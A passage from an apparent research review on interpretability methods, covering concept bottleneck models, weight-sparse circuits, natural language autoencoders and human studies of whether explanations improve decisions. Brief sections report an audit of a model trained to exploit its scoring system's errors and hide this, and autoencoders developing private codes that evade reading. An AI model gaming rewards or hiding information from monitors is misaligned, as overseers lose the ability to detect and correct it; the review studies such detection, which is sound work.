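Much of this effect may be chance, because the steered runs seem to have sampled each answer at random. Steerling originally caught 36% of the doctor's emergencies. If every case were equally hard and each run were a fresh attempt, we would expect it to catch about 36% of those it had missed and miss about 64% of those it had caught. The runs with random concepts came close to this, at 31% and 62%. The concept library may also lack the concepts this task needs, since Atlas built it from general text, although Basu and colleagues describe it as medical. The test therefore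 gives no evidence that people can correct Steerling through its concepts, but doesn't rule this out.

Basu and colleagues ran the post-hoc methods on a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing features in a sparse autoencoder had no effect, but they had trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, which is too many for a sparse representation. Pushing the model's representation in the direction that separated caught emergencies from missed ones worked better. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed emergencies but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught, though they ran no random control at that strength.

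A probe on Qwen distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.98. But a doctor had written 132 of the 144 emergencies, while 188 of the 256 other cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would reach about 0.83.

### Constraints without a list of topics

Designers can also make a language model simpler without deciding what any part of it stands for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small models similar to GPT-2 while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, as in a pathway-masked network, but the connections are learned during training rather than taken from a database.

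To test whether this helped, the researchers chose simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do each one. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuit is small enough to follow:

1. One number in the representation marks single quotation marks, and another marks double ones.
2. Two units in the first layer turn these into a signal that a quotation mark is present and a signal for its type.
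3. An attention step near the end finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
4. The model outputs the matching mark.

The circuit still works without the rest of the model, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail. This is strong causal evidence, and it required no labels. Researchers named the parts afterwards, when they recognised what each one was doing. They could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

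A circuit found on one task may also do other things on other text, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses language models to test whether individual weights make sense across all the training text.

Sparser weights made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that it is difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, less than 1% of Steerling's size. In a post with the same title, a member of the team says that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that developers will probably never train frontier models this way. The team has early results on using the method to explain ordinary models instead.

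*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) instead builds in knowledge about types of reasoning. It uses variational autoencoders to compress sentences and supervises them with labels for inference rules. A rule might replace a term with a more specific one, turning "metals conduct electricity" and "iron is a metal" into "iron conducts electricity". After training, examples of different rules form separate clusters in the representation, and the labels give people some control over the type of inference. Separate clusters, like a probe's accuracy, don't show that the model uses the rules to reach its conclusions.

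### Describing a finished model in words

Recent post-hoc methods for language models go beyond probes and lists of features. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to answer questions about another model's behaviour. The assistant's encoder compresses that model's representation into a short list of active concepts, and its decoder must answer from that list. They train the assistant first on large amounts of ordinary text, then on questions.

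The tests check whether the assistant can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), hints the model used secretly, concepts planted in the model's representation, and facts the model has inferred about the user. The concepts became easier to describe as training data increased. The design is a concept bottleneck for the explanation because the assistant's answer has to depend on the listed concepts. However, the original model never uses the list, so the concepts may not match the ones behind its behaviour.

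*Natural language autoencoders* replace the list with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model. One stays frozen and supplies a representation h from a single token. Another, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The last, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover h. Training minimises

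‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, so the researchers start by teaching it to imitate summaries of the text that h came from. After this step, the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in h. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

Researchers can test a description of a model's representation by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had to complete a rhyme about a hungry animal, and the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, converted both versions of the description back into representations, and added the difference between them to the model's own representation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

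In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even ones earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit did not contain the answer it was meant to produce. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

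The descriptions have also helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

A more controlled test used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor without access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

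### Can a false description pass the test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often include false details. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur across several tokens. Training hardly reduced the rate of false claims, even as the reconstructions improved.

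Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from the training goal. A description succeeds if it contains enough information to identify the representation, and a false sentence can do that. If the verbaliser always mentions the same king when the text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the name indicates Korean history. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, in which descriptions picked out the right representation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same representations better than the descriptions did.

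*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. On a publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model, reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The 2% is a lower bound because the method detected only 28% of topics that the representation did contain. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true figure might still be only around 7%.

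Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording, though it could still use the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their models, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. However, a code that replaced one king's name with another would probably survive paraphrasing.

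More training can make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which used Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind a mathematical answer or indicate when a book was written. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

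In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead change the reconstructor's goal from producing a single best guess to modelling the whole range of representations that would fit a description. This slowed the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in usefulness.

### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that arose without any special training. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a line of code that generates random numbers. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

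They collected many such experiments and asked another AI to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. It saw either the original conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about representations. None of the tools improved the predictions, even with different predictors or after an overnight search for better settings. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

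The methods therefore seem more useful for revealing what a model represents than for explaining why it acts. In Anthropic's audit, the hidden motive did not appear in the conversation, so reading the representation added information. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the predictor could already see most of the relevant clues. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. Qwen3-8B guessed an author's native language better from descriptions of its own representations than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

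Researchers could run the same test on Steerling by showing the predictor Steerling's concept contributions. Exact contributions would not guarantee correct predictions, because changing a prompt also changes how active the concepts are.

### What each approach costs

Guide Labs estimates training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations for Steerling's 8 billion weights and 1.35 trillion tokens. At 400 trillion operations a second per graphics processor, this would take about 45,000 processor-hours, not counting the labelling. By comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 processor-hours (a day and a half on 16 processors) for the main training stage of an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a model more than three times as large as Steerling.

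If a company needs a new model anyway, this comparison overstates the extra cost of Steerling, which is only the labelling and the additional training needed to make up for the module. A company that already has a frontier model would have to train a replacement, and nobody has shown that a concept module works at the scale of a frontier model.

Post-hoc descriptions take more computation to produce. Steerling's contributions come from the same calculation as its predictions, while a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each token it examines. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging representations over up to 256 tokens. Averaging worked well for information spread across a passage, such as signs that a model was inventing facts, but it blurred information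 concentrated at a single point.

Adding concepts to a dictionary of features, as Kulkarni and colleagues did for CLIP, also avoids retraining the original model. However, they tested the method on vision models, and a new feature can use only information that the existing representation already contains.

Dingeto's remedy falls between the two approaches. It continues training an existing model with small added classifiers that keep chosen content easy to read from the model's representation. In an experiment with 64 chosen words on Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes could then detect whether each word was present with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from 0.77 to 0.80 without this training. Prediction loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. The probes were more reliable than a new verbaliser, which still described the chosen content correctly less than half the time.

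## Which approach helps people more?

An explanation can match a model's computation exactly and still not help the person using it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people tasks and usually measure at least one of four outcomes: how well people predict the model's output, how often they notice its mistakes, how good their final decisions are, and how much they trust the model.

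An explanation can help people catch more of an AI's mistakes and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone gets 75 right. If the doctor accepts every AI diagnosis, the pair gets 80 right, but the doctor catches none of the AI's 20 mistakes. Now suppose an explanation makes the doctor more critical. The doctor corrects 10 of the mistakes but also overrules 15 correct diagnoses, so the pair gets 80 + 10 − 15 = 75 right.

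### Clear models and apartment prices

Experiments on simple models found this kind of divergence before anyone had tested concept bottlenecks on people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of linear formulas. The formulas had two or eight inputs, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. The results show how people use a formula, but they provide little evidence about representations that an encoder has learned.

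The experiments are still useful because they were so well controlled. The researchers chose the formulas and apartments so that the two-input and eight-input models gave the same price for almost every apartment. They varied only the number of inputs and whether people could see the formula. These are the average errors from the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, on ten apartments with typical features:

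| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | $331,000 |

People who could see the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, but their own estimates were no better. Having a model reduced their error by roughly $100,000, while the way the model was presented changed it by at most $16,000, which was not statistically significant. People with the short visible formula also said they were slightly more confident in the model than those with the long hidden formula, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

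The experiment also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models priced it far too high because their formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot this problem, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not see the formula.

This effect appeared again in the second experiment, but not in the third, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model's. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. If so, whether people make their own estimate first and whether they get a warning can matter more for catching mistakes than whether the model is transparent.

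### Simple models against explained black boxes

Two other experiments compared interpretable models with black boxes with post-hoc explanations. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) used two public policy tasks: predicting whether a Portuguese student would fail, and whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. For each task, they recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate.

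Each person used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest shown with or without SHAP values. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name the model's most important feature overall. Overall, neither question showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes.

The specific model mattered more than whether it was interpretable or a black box. People predicted outputs best with a black box alone in the education task and with a black box plus SHAP in the housing task. They were best at naming the most important feature with linear regression or SHAP, and worst with the decision tree, where they often picked the feature at the root. They also found the interpretable models more confusing.

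Everyone saw which features were most important to their model overall, so "black box" is a slightly misleading name here. Even the group without SHAP had a short post-hoc explanation, which may have been all they needed to answer these questions. Each person also answered each question only once per model, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Bell and colleagues also found that some people misunderstood the second question and named the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown.

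The other experiment tested whether people take a model's advice. Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, asked 80 people to predict students' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. One group received advice from a linear regression and saw which characteristics affected the grade. The other three groups received advice from a random forest, one with no explanation, one with an explanation of each prediction, and one with an explanation of the forest's general behaviour.

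People in all the groups improved their predictions, and they did not use the regression's advice more than the forest's. But the regression was wrong by 4.64 points on average and the forest by 2.90, and the researchers told participants these figures. Even someone who understood the regression perfectly had good reason to follow the forest more closely, so the experiment can't separate the effects of interpretability and accuracy.

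In all these experiments, the models started from facts that people already understood, such as a student's absences or the number of bedrooms in a house. A concept bottleneck for images has to recognise its concepts first and may get them wrong, so its users also have to check the concepts and can help by correcting them.

### People using concept bottlenecks

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept bottleneck models help people make better decisions. Across two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 observations, they compared people using a concept bottleneck model with people working alone and people using an opaque AI. The concept bottleneck model improved joint accuracy over both only when the task felt hard, the concepts were easy to identify, and people actively changed the concept values.

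The first two conditions limit where the approach is likely to be useful. People need little help on easy tasks, and if the concepts are hard to see, they can't tell whether the model has recognised them correctly. The approach would suit a difficult diagnosis that depends on simple visible signs, but many diagnoses are difficult because the signs are hard to see.

The third condition is harder to interpret because people decided for themselves whether to change a concept. Those who did may also have looked at each case more carefully, and careful people would probably make better decisions with any system. To find out how much the changes themselves help, researchers would have to assign people at random to make them.

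People did tend to step in at the right time. The odds that a participant changed at least one concept were about five times higher when the model had detected the concepts wrongly than when it had detected them correctly (odds ratio for correct against wrong 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28). But they rarely stepped in at all. The study's regression implies these rates for a typical participant:

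| Participants | Changed a concept when the model's were wrong | Changed a concept when the model's were right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could change concepts | 12% | 3% |
| Without those who never did | 35% | 10% |

Even people who used the feature therefore did not change the concepts in most cases where the model made a mistake. So the simulated corrections described earlier show how much a model could gain from a diligent user, which may be far more than it gains from a typical one.

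Bogani and colleagues also warn that inaccurate concepts may undermine trust. Losing trust is reasonable if a wrong concept suggests that the final answer is wrong too, a warning that a black box would not give. However, a leaky concept model can give the right answer even when a concept looks wrong, so users may reject a correct answer.

People also change concepts for reasons other than fixing mistakes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes one study with experts and another with lay people. About half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features in other ways. Lay people working with accurate models mostly made adjustments, and nearly 75% of their changes concerned whether a concept was present. The paper interprets this as people experimenting with the model to learn how it works.

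In both studies, people changed concepts less often over time. The paper suggests that they needed to experiment less once they understood the model, but acknowledges that the novelty may also have worn off. Lay people continued to make more changes when the concepts were wrong, which suggests that they had not simply lost interest. Still, a drop in activity is weak evidence of understanding. Asking people to predict the model's next answer, as in the apartment experiments, would test understanding more directly.

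If a concept bottleneck helps only people who actively change its concepts, and they do this less as they gain experience, the benefit in a short experiment may not last through months of use.

*Clarity* (2026) tested whether people could catch a concept model's mistakes. Participants saw the concepts behind the model's answer, with supporting ones in green and opposing ones in red, and judged from these alone whether the answer was correct. Models that scored well on the paper's measure, also called Clarity, tended to rely on a few relevant concepts, such as a bird's plumage pattern.

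An example from the paper shows why a short list could help. Thirteen concepts applied to an image of chaparral, a kind of shrubland. One model selected 20 concepts, 10 correct, and another selected 54, 11 correct. The second model found one more true concept, but its user would have to sort through 43 false ones, compared with 10 for the first.

People who judge a model's answer from its concepts alone can miss an important kind of mistake, in which the concepts fit the wrong answer. Suppose a model mistakes a crow for a raven and lists "heavy beak" and "shaggy throat" as its reasons. Ravens have both, so the answer looks correct to anyone who can't see the bird. A concise list of concepts can make a mistake easier to notice if the concepts don't fit the answer, but it can also make the mistake more convincing if they do.

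Concepts added after training can help people too. A summary by appliedAI describes a trial from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* in which 30 users edited a concept layer to remove misleading associations. For example, every training image with a keyboard might also contain a cat, while test images with a keyboard do not. Editing the layer improved average performance for all 30 users.

These users were repairing the model itself, so one good edit could improve its answers on many images. This may suit people better than checking concepts case by case, since they don't have to stay alert for every prediction. But the trial tested how well people can repair a model, not whether seeing the concepts would help them make a particular decision.

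### Sleep specialists and post-hoc explanations

Researchers have also tested post-hoc explanations with specialists doing their usual work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. A neural network suggested where arousals began. In one version, the scorers saw only these suggestions. In the other, they also saw the network's confidence, its decision threshold, and DeepLIFT attributions showing which signals had influenced it.

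The paper calls the second version a "white box", but both versions used the same network, and the attributions were post-hoc. Scorers received help either from the start or as a quality check after marking a recording themselves. The paper reports that explanations improved performance in the quality check by about 30%.

That figure compares the scorers' performance with the AI's. The table uses the F1 score, which is 1 if someone finds every arousal with no false alarms.

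| Type of help | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Scorers relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Quality check, without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, without explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The 30% is the relative difference between 0.90 and 0.69. The scorers' own F1 score was only about 13% higher with explanations (0.59 against 0.52), and much of the remaining difference is because the AI did worse on that recording. When the scorers had help from the start, their F1 score was lower with explanations than without.

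Each row also comes from a different patient's recording, which all eight scorers used. One recording may have been easier for people to score than another, so we can't tell how much of any difference came from the explanations. Giving half the scorers explanations for one recording and the other half explanations for a different one would have avoided this problem.

Whether the AI helped depends on which labels count as correct. Kraft and colleagues checked the scorers' marks on two recordings used for quality control. Measured against the hospital's labels, the scorers' average F1 score rose from 0.42 without the AI to 0.56 with it, but the AI had learned from that hospital's labels. Measured against a consensus of human scorers, the average was 0.57 both with and without the AI. The AI therefore brought the scorers closer to one hospital's way of marking arousals, which could make their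 work more consistent without making it more correct.

Explanations had a clearer effect on trust. Scorers rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, and rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions. But the explanations made the work take about twice as long. The median time rose from 38 to 66 minutes for the quality check, and from 18 to 36 minutes when scorers had help from the start. Some of this extra time was spent because scorers were instructed to engage with the explanations.

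Scorers' impressions were not always reliable. One scorer, who accepted many of the AI's suggestions, said it had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but this scorer's false alarms, measured against the consensus, rose from 156 to 236. Another said explanations made the work much faster, but took about twice as long with them during the quality check.

Senoner and colleagues' randomised experiment with radiologists, described at the start, gives better evidence that post-hoc explanations can improve decisions, because both groups examined the same X-rays. Explanations may also be more useful when they point to something an expert can check at a glance, such as a spot on an X-ray, than when they list influential signals in a long recording.

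### Written explanations without human readers

Many people can't read a chart of SHAP values, so some systems use a language model to turn the values into a few sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. All 2,730 judgments came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. No people took part, so the results can only suggest hypotheses about human readers.

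The written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. In one task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and general figures on the model's accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation.

A placebo test suggests that the content of the text had little effect. Judges given an explanation of a different week's forecast had an average confidence of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges given the right explanation and 3.81 for those given none. Accuracy was similar in all three groups. A human study could easily include the same control to test whether readers respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

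In the last task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs to make some forecasts unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts without written explanations and 15% with them. They conclude that the explanations gave false reassurance. But with explanations, the judges also wrongly flagged fewer of the normal forecasts, about 2% instead of 5%. This suggests that the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any forecast, and not necessarily worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. That would still be harmful wherever missing an unreliable forecast is worse than a false alarm.

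Human readers might benefit more than these judges did. The language models already had the SHAP values and could use them directly, so the text mostly repeated them. A person who can't interpret the values might learn something new from the sentences. But people may be at least as easily reassured by fluent text.

### Comparing the two kinds of concepts directly

None of these studies tested built-in and post-hoc concepts with the same people on the same task. Bell and colleagues came closest, since each participant used an interpretable model and a black box, but both models used ordinary features rather than concepts. Bogani and colleagues compared concept bottlenecks with an opaque AI and found that concepts can help under the right conditions, but concepts fitted to a finished model might have helped just as much.

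We also can't rank the approaches by comparing results across studies. The radiologists' improvement with heatmaps depended on their expertise and on those particular X-rays, and a concept bottleneck might have helped them more or less. So far, there is some evidence that each approach can improve decisions, but no good evidence that one helps people more than the other.

A direct test would have to avoid the problem in the grade experiment, where one model was more accurate than the other. Researchers could use the solution from the apartment experiments and choose images for which both models give the same answer, including some wrong answers. Each participant would see built-in concepts for some images and post-hoc concepts for others, assigned at random. For a third set, they would see concepts from an unrelated image, as a placebo. Participants should be able to edit the concepts in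 both systems, because if only one allowed editing, the test would also measure the effect of editing.

Using only images on which the models agree would isolate the effect of the explanations, but it would leave out the cases where one model is better. A hospital choosing between the two systems would also need results from an ordinary sample of patients, because a more accurate model could still lead to better decisions even if its explanations were less helpful.
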